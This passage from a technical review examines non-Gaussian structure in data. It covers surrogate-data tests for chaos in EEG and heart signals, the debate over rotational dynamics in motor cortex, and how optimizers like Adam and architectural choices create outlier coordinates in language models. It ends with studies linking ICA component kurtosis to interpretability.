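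Differences in contrast between patches cannot easily explain this result. If photographs were just Gaussian data with each patch scaled by a random factor, the whitened patches would have no preferred directions, and training would return arbitrary patterns. The shapes of the learned patterns are therefore better evidence of structure in images than the kurtosis of their outputs. They are weaker evidence about the brain, because a resemblance between patterns and cells does not show how the cells came to be that way.

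### Surrogates for irregular signals

In the 1980s, many scientists hoped to find chaos in heartbeats and brain recordings. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and may have only a few variables, but its output looks random. One common measure was the correlation dimension, which indicates roughly how many variables the system needs. To compute it, researchers turn the signal into a series of states, usually by grouping each value with a few earlier ones, and count the pairs of states within a distance $r$ of each other. If the count grows like $r^D$ for small $r$, then $D$ is the dimension. A low, fractional value looked like a sign of chaos, but Luo, Nakamura and Small point out in *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* that some kinds of correlated noise also give finite, fractional values.

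Theiler, Galdrikian and colleagues developed the surrogate method to avoid claims of chaos where correlated noise could explain the data. Their best-known null hypothesis, from 1992, is that a linear Gaussian process with constant coefficients produced the signal. In the simplest such processes, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh Gaussian noise. The surrogates come from randomising phases:

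1. Take the Fourier transform of the signal $s_1,\dots,s_N$, which writes it as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude $|S_k|$ and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall.
2. Keep the amplitudes and replace the phases with random angles $\alpha_k$ between 0 and $2\pi$.
3. Add the waves up again around the signal's mean $\bar s$. For odd $N$ this gives

$$\tilde s_n=\bar s+\frac{2}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=1}^{(N-1)/2}|S_k|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\alpha_k\right).$$

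The amplitudes determine the autocorrelation, which is how strongly values a given time apart vary together. Randomising the phases destroys any structure that depends on how the waves line up, such as a sharp spike, which needs many waves to peak at once. Like the Cholesky factorisation for activations, this method keeps the signal's mean and covariance and randomises the rest.

Schreiber and Schmitz show how little it takes to reject a Gaussian null. They generate a signal by the rule $x_n=0.9\,x_{n-1}+\eta_n$, where $\eta_n$ is Gaussian noise, and record its cube. The recording has bursts that someone might attribute to groups of neurons synchronizing. The cube of a Gaussian variable has an excess kurtosis of 43.2, so a Gaussian null is strongly rejected. But the bursts come entirely from the measurement, which cubes ordinary Gaussian fluctuations.

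Researchers responded by adding such distortions to the null hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz describe the aim of surrogate testing as finding "the least interesting explanation that cannot be ruled out". The amplitude-adjusted method replaces the recorded values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and then puts the original values back according to the new ranks. The resulting surrogates have the same distribution of values as the recording and approximately the same autocorrelation. For the cubed signal, surrogates with these two properties have the same bursts as the original.

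Flaws in surrogates can create a false difference from the data or obscure a real one. The Fourier transform treats a signal as if it repeated forever, so a mismatch between its first and last values acts as a sudden jump. Randomising the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as fine roughness, which makes even a linear signal look different from its surrogates. In one example, Schreiber and Schmitz fixed this by trimming 1,500 points to 1,350 so that the ends matched. Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, found a flaw that can obscure real differences. The standard amplitude-adjusted methods start with random phases, but the later steps that restore the recording's values and spectrum can make those phases correlated. For data from a well-known chaotic system, the relative difference in prediction error between data and surrogates was 0.33 and 0.51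 for the two standard methods, and 0.70 when the researchers imposed random phases at every step.

### The dispute over chaos in the EEG

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Early analyses found low correlation dimensions in EEG recordings, which suggested that a system with few variables produced the signal. Theiler and Rapp (1996), in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, reanalysed recordings from healthy people and traced the result to oversampling. The recordings sampled the signal so often that neighbouring values were almost equal. Many states were therefore close together only because they came from nearly the same moment, and counting such pairs distorts the estimated dimension.

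Theiler and Rapp used a version of the algorithm less sensitive to this problem and compared the recordings with linear Gaussian surrogates. They concluded that filtered noise might describe the recordings better than a low-dimensional system. The correlation dimension also distinguished poorly between rest and mental activity. They did not rule out finding structure with other measures or by analysing several channels together.

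In *Nonlinearity in normal human EEG*, Paluš (1996) used a stronger test and rejected the linear null for every EEG recording, but still found no chaos. Paluš analysed about two hours of waking and sleeping EEG from five volunteers, with about 1.4 million usable samples per recording in the surrogate tests. The test statistic measured the information shared by values at different times. It differed from the average of 30 surrogates by about ten standard deviations in one waking recording and by tens of standard deviations in one sleep recording. A second statistic, sensitive only to linear correlations, showed no difference, so faulty surrogates did not cause the result.

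He also checked for a property specific to chaos. In a chaotic system, earlier values carry less information about a later one as the time between them grows, and the rate of this decline measures how quickly the system becomes unpredictable. The EEG showed such a decline, but so did its linear surrogates. Paluš proposed that the signal mixes randomness with oscillations whose properties change over time. He suggested that his evidence against the linear null was stronger than that of earlier studies, including Theiler and Rapp's, because his recordings were so long, but the additional data did not make chaos any more likely.

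Schreiber and Schmitz reached a similar conclusion about a recording from inside the brain during an epileptic seizure. A simple method predicted the next value more accurately in the recording than in any of 99 surrogates, which rejects the null at the 99% level. But its typical error was more than half the signal's typical size, so the signal seemed unlikely to come from a predictable low-dimensional system. Other researchers had called similar recordings chaotic, and another group had suggested a noisy repeating cycle, but the test could not distinguish between these explanations.

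### Signals that change over time

The linear null also assumes that the process stays the same throughout the recording. Surrogates are stationary by construction, but the data may not be, a problem that *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls the nonstationarity trap.

In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer measured how easily this leads to rejection. He simulated a linear oscillator driven by Gaussian noise, with a period of about ten time steps, and made its amplitude rise and fall by 30% over a cycle of 250 steps. The change was hardly visible in a plot, and the spectrum looked unchanged. With 8,192 samples and 50 surrogates, the test clearly rejected the null at the 5% level. Varying the oscillator's period by 15% had the same effect. Neither signal contained chaos or any nonlinear interaction between successive values. The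 amplitude change is a milder version of the unequal stretching that gives Gaussian vectors heavy tails, and by the same formula it produces an excess kurtosis of about 0.5.

One solution is to let the surrogates change over time too. For a series of financial data whose volatility drifted, Schreiber and Schmitz built surrogates with the same autocorrelation up to five days and the same running mean and variance over 100-day windows. They measured how differently each series behaved when run backwards, and found no discrepancy between the data and 19 such surrogates. *Surrogate data for non-stationary signals* reports numerical evidence that a simpler method, building surrogates separately for successive segments, can work when the drift is slow. This method does not cover sudden jumps or spikes.

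Heartbeats need a different null again. They are so obviously periodic that nobody would believe a linear Gaussian account of them, and rejecting it teaches us nothing. A more plausible dull explanation is a fixed cycle with noise. One way to test it is to cut the signal into individual beats and shuffle them, but Luo and colleagues note that this often leaves breaks where the pieces join. Small, Yu and Harrison (2001), in *Surrogate Test for Pseudoperiodic Time Series Data*, avoided the cutting:

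1. Turn the signal into a series of states, each made of several values a fixed time apart.
2. Start at a randomly chosen state.
3. Pick a nearby state at random, with closer ones more likely, and move to the state that followed it in the recording.
4. Repeat until the surrogate is long enough, and keep the first value of each state.

A parameter $\rho$ sets how far the random choice can reach. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) explains that the surrogate replays the recording if $\rho$ is very small and is close to a random shuffle if $\rho$ is very large. In between, each cycle keeps its shape but the relation between one cycle and the next disappears. Small and colleagues applied the test to electrocardiograms from normal and abnormal heart rhythms. Rejecting this null is more informative than rejecting the linear one, because it is evidence against a noisy cycle having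 produced the signal.

### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues reported a striking pattern in recordings from monkeys that were reaching for targets. They summarised the activity of the recorded neurons by six principal components, written as a vector $X$, and fitted the equation

$$\dot X = M X,\qquad M^\top=-M .$$

The condition on $M$ makes the change in $X$ perpendicular to $X$ itself, so $X$ circles the origin. With this method, called jPCA, they found planes in which the activity rotated in the same direction for many different reaches. They took this as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the population's present state drives the next one, rather than merely representing features of the movement such as direction.

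Neural recordings have simpler properties that could make such patterns likely. Activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar movements produce similar responses. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham designed a control for these properties that compares recordings with surrogate data. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people*, a study that applied the control to people with paralysis, explains that the surrogates match the real data's means and correlations across times, neurons and conditions (types of movement, such as a reach along a particular path). The surrogates are otherwise as random as possible, which makes them Gaussian. Elsayed and Cunningham found stronger rotations in the motor cortex recordings than in the surrogates, so smooth responses and these correlations were not enough to explain the rotations.

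But *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* notes that the surrogates keep the three kinds of covariance separately and discard the interactions between them. If one neuron always fires 50 milliseconds before another, that is an interaction between neurons and time, so the surrogates need not reproduce it. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, argued that a consistent firing order is enough to produce rotations. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine wave, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

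They looked for such an order in Churchland's own data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 conditions. Sorting the neurons by when their activity peaked showed a wave running through the population, and the order was roughly the same across conditions. They then simulated 218 neurons with almost no resemblance to motor cortex. Each had a single bump of activity, one millisecond later than the previous neuron's, with a random height in each condition. jPCA produced circles from these data when the whole wave started at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the other half, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

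The different starting times matter because jPCA, by default, subtracts each neuron's average response over all conditions before it fits the equation. Churchland and colleagues included this step to remove rotations common to every condition, which might have trivial causes. The step also removes a firing sequence that is the same in every condition, and when the simulated wave always started at the same time, jPCA returned noise. Lebedev and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, which they consider arbitrary, and they obtained circles again by turning it off.

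Their test on the real recordings is harder to interpret. They shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron, which kept the firing order but broke up the responses that belonged to the same reach. The principal components still curved, but default jPCA returned noise until the researchers delayed half of the conditions by 100 milliseconds. The unshuffled recordings had given rotations without any added delay, so they seem to contain some coordination specific to each reach, beyond a fixed firing order. However, the simulation shows that a fixed order can pass through the subtraction if the sequence starts earlier in some conditions than in others.

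Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, had already found that simulated neurons tuned to movement velocity produce rotations if they respond with different delays. They nevertheless judged a dynamical system the better explanation of real neural activity, based on a test that reassigns each neuron's responses between conditions while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. In this test, the simulated rotations did not depend specifically on which response belonged to which condition. Lebedev and colleagues object that such reassignments can produce data on which jPCA fails even though a rotation is present.

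Lebedev and colleagues also used ordinary linear regression to map the recorded neural activity onto two arbitrary shapes, a circle and a figure of eight. Both fits held for conditions left out of the fitting. The responses are similar enough across conditions for almost any smooth curve to carry over, so a pattern that holds on new data can still have a shape that the analyst chose. This is a fair criticism of inferring a mechanism from a picture of rotation, but it does not explain why the real recordings beat the surrogates.

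Rotations that clearly exceed those in the surrogates could still come from several mechanisms. The feedback-controller study argues that rotations should also appear if motor cortex uses signals from the body to correct a movement as it unfolds. It also found that some rotations were no longer significant against the surrogates when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle signals. A test can therefore miss rotations that are present because it includes too few neurons.

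In all three fields, the most useful step was to identify an ordinary cause and include it in the comparison. Varying contrast accounted for the kurtosis of image filters. For brain waves, surrogates that allowed for distortion, drift or a noisy cycle ruled out explanations that a linear Gaussian null could not. In motor cortex, Elsayed and Cunningham accounted for smoothness and correlations in their comparison, but not for firing order. Surrogates that also kept each neuron's place in the sequence, and let its starting time vary between reaches as in the recordings, would test Lebedev's explanation directly.

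## Training experiments: outlier coordinates caused by the optimizer

Neuroscientists have to imitate suspected causes of non-Gaussianity in surrogate data, because they can't remove those causes from a monkey's motor cortex. Researchers who study language models can remove a suspected cause and retrain the network. They have done this for one conspicuous kind of non-Gaussianity, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest. Changing the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training) together with a few details of the architecture removes most of these outliers, and the model still predicts text about as well.

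### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

An outlier coordinate has unusually large values in most activations. Tim Dettmers, who works on low-precision language models, drew attention to coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears at only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a definition that requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

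Massive activations have little to do with what a token means. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, placing every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In each model, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. Attention normally lets a token draw on earlier ones, but the first token has only itself to draw on. For that token, attention therefore reduces to the same linear map in every text and turns the activation towards one particular direction. One or two early layers strongly amplify anything along that direction, and the large values stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them.

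A coordinate that is close to 50 for every token only shifts the mean, and a normally distributed coordinate with a wide spread only has a large variance. Gaussian surrogates reproduce both of these outliers, but not massive activations. Suppose a researcher cuts text into pieces of 256 tokens, and one coordinate is huge at the first token of each piece and negligible elsewhere. That coordinate essentially has two values and takes the large one for one token in 256, so its excess kurtosis is about 251. Rescaling all activations to the same length, as some researchers do before ICA, shrinks the spike but does not remove it.

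### How Elhage and colleagues narrowed down the cause

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why outliers line up with individual coordinates. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices that can mix the coordinates in any way, so a feature should be no more likely to point along a coordinate axis than in any other direction. Their 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them exceeded a threshold of 6 at least once in a test of about 131,000 tokens.

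To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis across the $d$ coordinates of a single activation $x$:

$$K(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the coordinates. They did not subtract 3, so the Gaussian value is 3. The excess kurtosis in the Gaussian test takes one direction and compares many tokens, whereas $K$ takes one token and compares its coordinates. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation look like draws from a Gaussian, and $K$ should average 3. The measured values were far higher. When the researchers applied one random rotation to the same activations, $K$ fell to almost exactly 3.

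They then tested two possible causes, layer normalisation and rounding. Layer normalisation rescales each activation before it enters a layer and multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor. A model with a single factor for all coordinates performed just as well, and its tails were as heavy or slightly heavier. Rounding might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models with random rotations built in from the start learned as well as the original.

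The models with built-in rotations also suggested a cause. In one, a single random rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates in which the layers compute. $K$ was about 3 in the residual stream, but the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' own coordinates. In another, every read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost vanished. Outliers therefore seem to form in the coordinates that the layers' weights use, and mostly when all the layers share those coordinates. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, makes updates that depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, but allowed that some unidentified mechanism might contribute.

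### How Adam breaks rotational symmetry

Plain gradient descent has no preferred coordinates, and Adam does. The difference comes from a single division.

1. A layer reads an activation $x$ by computing $W_{\text{in}}x$, and adds its output $W_{\text{out}}h$ to the residual stream. Take any rotation $R$, and replace $x$ by $Rx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, the layer computes the same $h$ as before. As long as normalisation also treats all coordinates alike, the rotated model makes the same predictions.
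2. Gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Rotating the model rotates its gradient in the same way, so after every step the rotated model is still a rotated copy of the original. No coordinate becomes special.
3. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, of its gradient, and $v$, of its squared gradient. It changes the weight by $-\eta\,m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Because of the division by $\sqrt v$, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.
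4. The result of this division depends on the axes, so a model and its rotated copy drift apart.

For example, suppose two weights have the gradient $(1,\,0.01)$. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, so its direction is $(1,1)$, ignoring the minus sign. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(0.70,\,0.71)$ and Adam again moves along $(1,1)$, but this is the direction $(1,0)$ in the original axes. Gradient descent would move along $(1,\,0.01)$ in the original axes in both cases.

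This explains how Adam can single out coordinates, but not why their values become so large. McClendon and colleagues found part of the answer by examining the weights that write to the largest coordinates in Pythia, a family of openly released models. The raw gradient would grow these weights at a relative rate of about 0.0001, while weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would shrink them at a rate of 0.01. After Adam's division, the growth rate from the gradient exceeded the decay rate for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. The measurement does not explain why some large coordinates survive to the end of training and others collapse.

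### Training with other optimizers

Two researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple, computer-generated children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis across coordinates rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

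Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *From Attention to Activation*, using a 130-million-parameter model built like GPT-2. They also introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It still performs Adam's division, but not in the coordinates of the weights.

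| Optimizer | Kurtosis across coordinates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, eight times longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The run with SGD and momentum shows that low kurtosis is not a sign of an undertrained model. It had the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of the five runs, though only after much longer training. OrthoAdam came close to Adam's perplexity in the same number of steps.

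A rotation that adapts during training also reduces outlier coordinates. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) used SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns from the gradients. They measured how much typical activation size varies across coordinates, on a scale where 1 means equal sizes. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced this measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

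The optimizer also affects how sparse activations are. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices instead of scaling each weight's update separately. After otherwise similar training, the AdamW models' activations were much sparser across coordinates than the Muon models'. Sparsity in individual coordinates is weak evidence for concepts because changing the optimizer can change it even when the training text is the same.

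### Changing the softmax as well

Adam explains the large values at ordinary tokens better than it explains those at the first token. Attention gives each token a set of weights on itself and the tokens before it, and a function called the softmax forces these weights to add up to one. An attention head (one of several units that do this in parallel) must therefore put its weight somewhere even when nothing relevant is available. The first token is the only one that all the others can see, and much of the spare weight goes there. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator:

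$$\text{softmax-1}(a_i)=\frac{e^{a_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{a_j}} .$$

The weights can now add up to less than one, so a head can attend to nothing. The researchers trained two kinds of 130-million-parameter model with each change separately and with both. In the table, "first token preferred" is the share of cases, over all tokens and heads, in which the first token received the most attention.

| Model and change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | First token preferred | Perplexity |
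|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, neither | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 type, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 type, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 type, both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 type, neither | 435.0 | 170.0 | 10.5% | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 type, softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1.6% | 17.2 |
| Llama 2 type, OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 10.3% | 17.4 |
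| Llama 2 type, both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7% | 17.3 |

In the GPT-2-type models, the two changes have mostly separate effects. Softmax-1 removes the attention to the first token, and OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers at later tokens. In the Llama-2-type models, OrthoAdam alone has almost no effect, so Adam cannot be the only cause of the outliers. However, adding OrthoAdam to softmax-1 reduces the kurtosis at later tokens from 181.2 to 6.9.

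Kaul and colleagues also trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest, the two changes together reduced the kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1 and at later tokens from 352 to 3.0. The maximum $K$ with 2,048 coordinates is about 2,046, reached when a single coordinate holds everything, so the original model was not far from that extreme at the first token. The share of cases in which the first token was preferred fell from 65% to 3.3%. Perplexity was 13.3 with the changes and 13.4 without them. Storing the weights in only four bits each raised the modified model's perplexity to 13.6 and the standard model's to more than 3,500.

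Kaul and colleagues' modified models also use a single learned scale for all coordinates in layer normalisation, instead of a separate scale for each. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and softmax-1 but restored ordinary layer normalisation, kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model rose from 3.0 to 188.4. Restoring the ordinary softmax instead raised it to 323.0. When Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scales but kept Adam, the outliers remained. Separate scales are therefore not necessary for outliers, but they can be enough to produce them once Adam's preference for coordinates is gone.

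Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result at larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon, a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Muon alone does not suppress the outliers sufficiently.

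### Causes other than Adam

Researchers can also keep Adam and remove most of the outliers by changing the architecture. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with AdamW. The largest activation in their standard model was 3,818. Adding normalisation at the output of each layer reduced it to 520, and also changing how attention normalises its inputs reduced it to 92. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate reduced it to 153. Perplexity was 10.1 in the standard model and between 9.8 and 10.0 in the others. All the models still directed much of their attention to the first token, so this pattern does not require massive activations.

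He et al. had already removed the usual normalisation layers from models trained with AdamW and made other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, their measure of unevenness exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the modified one, with a similar loss. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation layers and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately.

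The residual stream may also contribute to outlier coordinates. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary 24-layer transformers with versions in which each layer's output replaces its input instead of being added to it. In the ordinary models, KL Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, reduced excess kurtosis relative to AdamW but left it high. In the models without a residual stream, excess kurtosis stayed close to zero, though their average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 43.5%, compared with 44.9% for the ordinary model with AdamW.

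Their explanation is that a layer that mixes many coordinates averages out heavy tails, while a residual connection passes the old coordinates through unmixed. But Kaul and colleagues kept the residual connections and still obtained a kurtosis of 3. Residual connections therefore seem to preserve outliers that arise elsewhere. The ordinary softmax may be one source, since Ji and colleagues used it in their models.

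Weight decay affects the size of massive activations more than whether they appear. In the models of Sun and colleagues, removing it raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of weight decay in a 51-million-parameter model and found that the peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$. They also compared three training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the token with the massive activations were different in each run (357, 130 and 966; 110, 345 and 27; 424, 584 and 216), so a coordinate's number evidently has no fixed meaning.

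A trained model may still depend on its outliers. In one of these Pythia models, removing the three largest coordinates together reduced attention to the token that carries them by 0.08, while removing any one of them reduced it by at most 0.015. Massive activations can therefore satisfy the learning claim and the use claim. They even satisfy the concept claim in a weak sense, because "the first token of the text" predicts most of them, but this describes a position in the text, not its content. The retrained models show that language models can work without massive activations, even if a particular model has come to depend on them.

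### Slanted directions can remain non-Gaussian

None of these experiments shows that activations become Gaussian in every direction. When Elhage and colleagues rotated their activations, $K$ fell to 3, but the shape of the distribution did not change. ICA on the rotated data would find the original directions, rotated the same way, with the same excess kurtosis. A low $K$ means only that the large values no longer line up with the coordinate axes.

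In the earlier example with random normal token embeddings, $K$ is about 3 for every token, yet the excess kurtosis along the embedding of the 1% token is 74. Mixing in Ji and colleagues' models could likewise hide sources that ICA would recover, as in the mixed-ReLU example.

Kaul and colleagues illustrate the effect of rotation with an idealised activation, $x=\alpha e_i+z$, where $\alpha$ is a large value on coordinate $i$ and $z$ is standard normal noise that represents the informative part. A suitable rotation spreads $\alpha$ evenly over all coordinates and leaves a kurtosis of 3. But the calculation assumes that $z$ is normal, and any concepts would have to be in $z$.

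Their pairs of trained models would allow a better test. Someone could run ICA or an SAE on both models in a pair and compare each model with its own Gaussian surrogates. If a gap remained in the model without outliers, outlier coordinates could not have caused it, though token frequencies or other ordinary causes could have.

Some evidence suggests that structure off the axes affects a model's output. In 2026, Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token (a word or word piece) and ranked other directions by how much activations varied along them across prompts. Scrambling the few directions with the most variance changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts, while scrambling a random set of directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. Outlier coordinates may account for part of the variance along the top directions, so an experiment on models trained without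 such coordinates would be more convincing.

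## Correlation studies: are the least Gaussian directions the most interpretable?

Changing the optimizer and architecture can remove outlier coordinates, but it does not show whether the remaining non-Gaussian directions correspond to concepts. Researchers can study this by comparing directions within a single model. If non-Gaussianity is a sign of meaning, the directions with the heaviest tails should be the easiest to describe. There is some evidence that they are, but this could also be because the directions with the heaviest tails merely respond to individual words.

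### Why a single concept should stand out

Suppose a network represents concepts as independent directions that are rarely active. Activations along a random direction mix many concepts and look nearly Gaussian, while activations along one concept's direction keep that concept's rare large values. A search for heavy-tailed directions could then separate the concepts without labels.

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 and tested it on their SAE latents. They correlated each latent's auto-interpretability score with simple statistics of its activations, across all layers and five dictionary sizes. The correlation with kurtosis was 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table. The correlation was roughly 0.2 for skewness and 0.02 for variance. Heavy tails therefore predicted the score better than variance did, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6%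 of the variation in scores.

The scoring method may have produced part of this correlation. A language model predicted each latent's activity on ten short text fragments, five of which contained some of its highest activations. A heavy-tailed latent is close to zero in most places and very high in a few, so a description that names the word at the peaks can score well. A description of a nearly Gaussian latent has to account for many moderate values too. SAE latents still beat the alternatives when Cunningham and colleagues scored them on random fragments alone, but the paper reported the kurtosis correlation only for the mixed fragments.

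### Kurtosis in three language models

Liu and Han make the most thorough case for non-Gaussianity. They ran ICA on GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues, ICA was the best alternative to SAEs but did not beat them overall. Liu and Han attribute ICA's shortfall to the software. With a million activations per layer, ICA initially converged in only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. It converged in 10 after they scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a fit once 95% of its components had settled. For layers that still failed, they looked for fewer components.

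They then measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction in each layer. It was close to zero for random directions, higher for the directions in public SAEs and highest for ICA components. The ICA result is unsurprising because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs do not maximise kurtosis, although their sparsity penalty favours latents that are usually zero and occasionally large.

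Equalising the lengths removes one uninteresting cause of heavy tails. If differences in length still mattered, the kurtosis of random directions would also have risen, but it stayed near zero. However, the scaling does not remove the heavy tails that come from token frequency.

Random directions are also a weak baseline for directions found by a search. This matters little for GPT-2 small, because half of the 50 components that Liu and Han examined by hand had an excess kurtosis of at least 24, far above the 0.58 obtained by pointing a direction at one sample of pure noise.

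The kurtosis that noise alone can produce matters more for the token embeddings. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, each with a vector of 2,304 coordinates. If all these vectors were Gaussian noise, a direction pointing at one of them would have an excess kurtosis of about 20. One of the Gemma embedding components, which responds to "kick", has an excess kurtosis of only 13, so its kurtosis alone is no evidence of structure. The tokens it responds to are better evidence, because they include both "Kick" and "kicks", which noise would group only by chance.

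### Labels for 150 components

Liu and Han tested whether the components mean anything by having experts label 50 random components from each model. The experts looked at the text where a component scored highest, proposed a description, and tested it on new sentences that should or should not activate the component. They found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of the labels.

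The tests on new sentences support the concept claim. One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after". It scored −22.7 in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after" (the sign is arbitrary). Another component seems to respond to writing about video games. In a sentence about healers who get overwhelmed during a fight, it scored 16.4 and was the strongest component at the tested word. In a sentence with the same grammar about an overworked office team, it scored −0.3 and ranked 471st.

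A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 of them supported and 6 partly supported. This expert saw the original labels, wrote the test sentences and graded the results, so the check was not blind. Nobody labelled random directions or principal components in the same way for comparison, so we don't know how many of those would also have received a usable label.

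Liu and Han list the kurtosis and label of every component in the sample, which allows a direct check of whether less Gaussian components were easier to label:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | With a high-confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 |
| Above 1.2 and below 10 | 26 | 22 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 |

The nearly Gaussian components were much harder to label. Among the rest, kurtosis made little difference, as the experts were confident about 85% of the middle group and 91% of the top group. High kurtosis also did not guarantee a label, since one component with a kurtosis of 75 responded to apostrophes in a pattern that the experts could not work out.

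The boundaries in this table were chosen after the fact to fit the data, and the lowest group is small, but the contrast is large. Two things besides a link between kurtosis and meaning could explain it. The labelling software displayed each component's kurtosis, so the experts may have expected components with low values to be less meaningful. Some of these components may also be blends of meaningful quantities, such as height and test scores, because ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources.

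### How much context a component needs

The most common label was a single word, given to 54 of the 150 components. Another 33 responded to short phrases and 11 to surface forms, such as words beginning with a certain letter. One GPT-2 component responds to semicolons and has an excess kurtosis of 92, close to the 95 of a binary variable that is on for one token in a hundred.

Liu and Han measured this dependence on single words with what they call the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens that the model needs to see before a component responds as it did in the full text. They computed it as follows:

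1. Find the position where the component's score is largest in absolute value. Collect the positions where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large, usually about 20.
2. For each position $t$ in a text $x$, run the model on only the last $k$ tokens up to that position, starting with $k=1$, and recompute the scores of all components.
3. Let $\mathrm{erf}_j(x,t)$ be the smallest $k$ at which component $j$ is again among the 15 strongest, with its original sign. If this has not happened by $k=11$, use 11.
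4. Average over the set $\mathcal{E}_j$ of collected positions:

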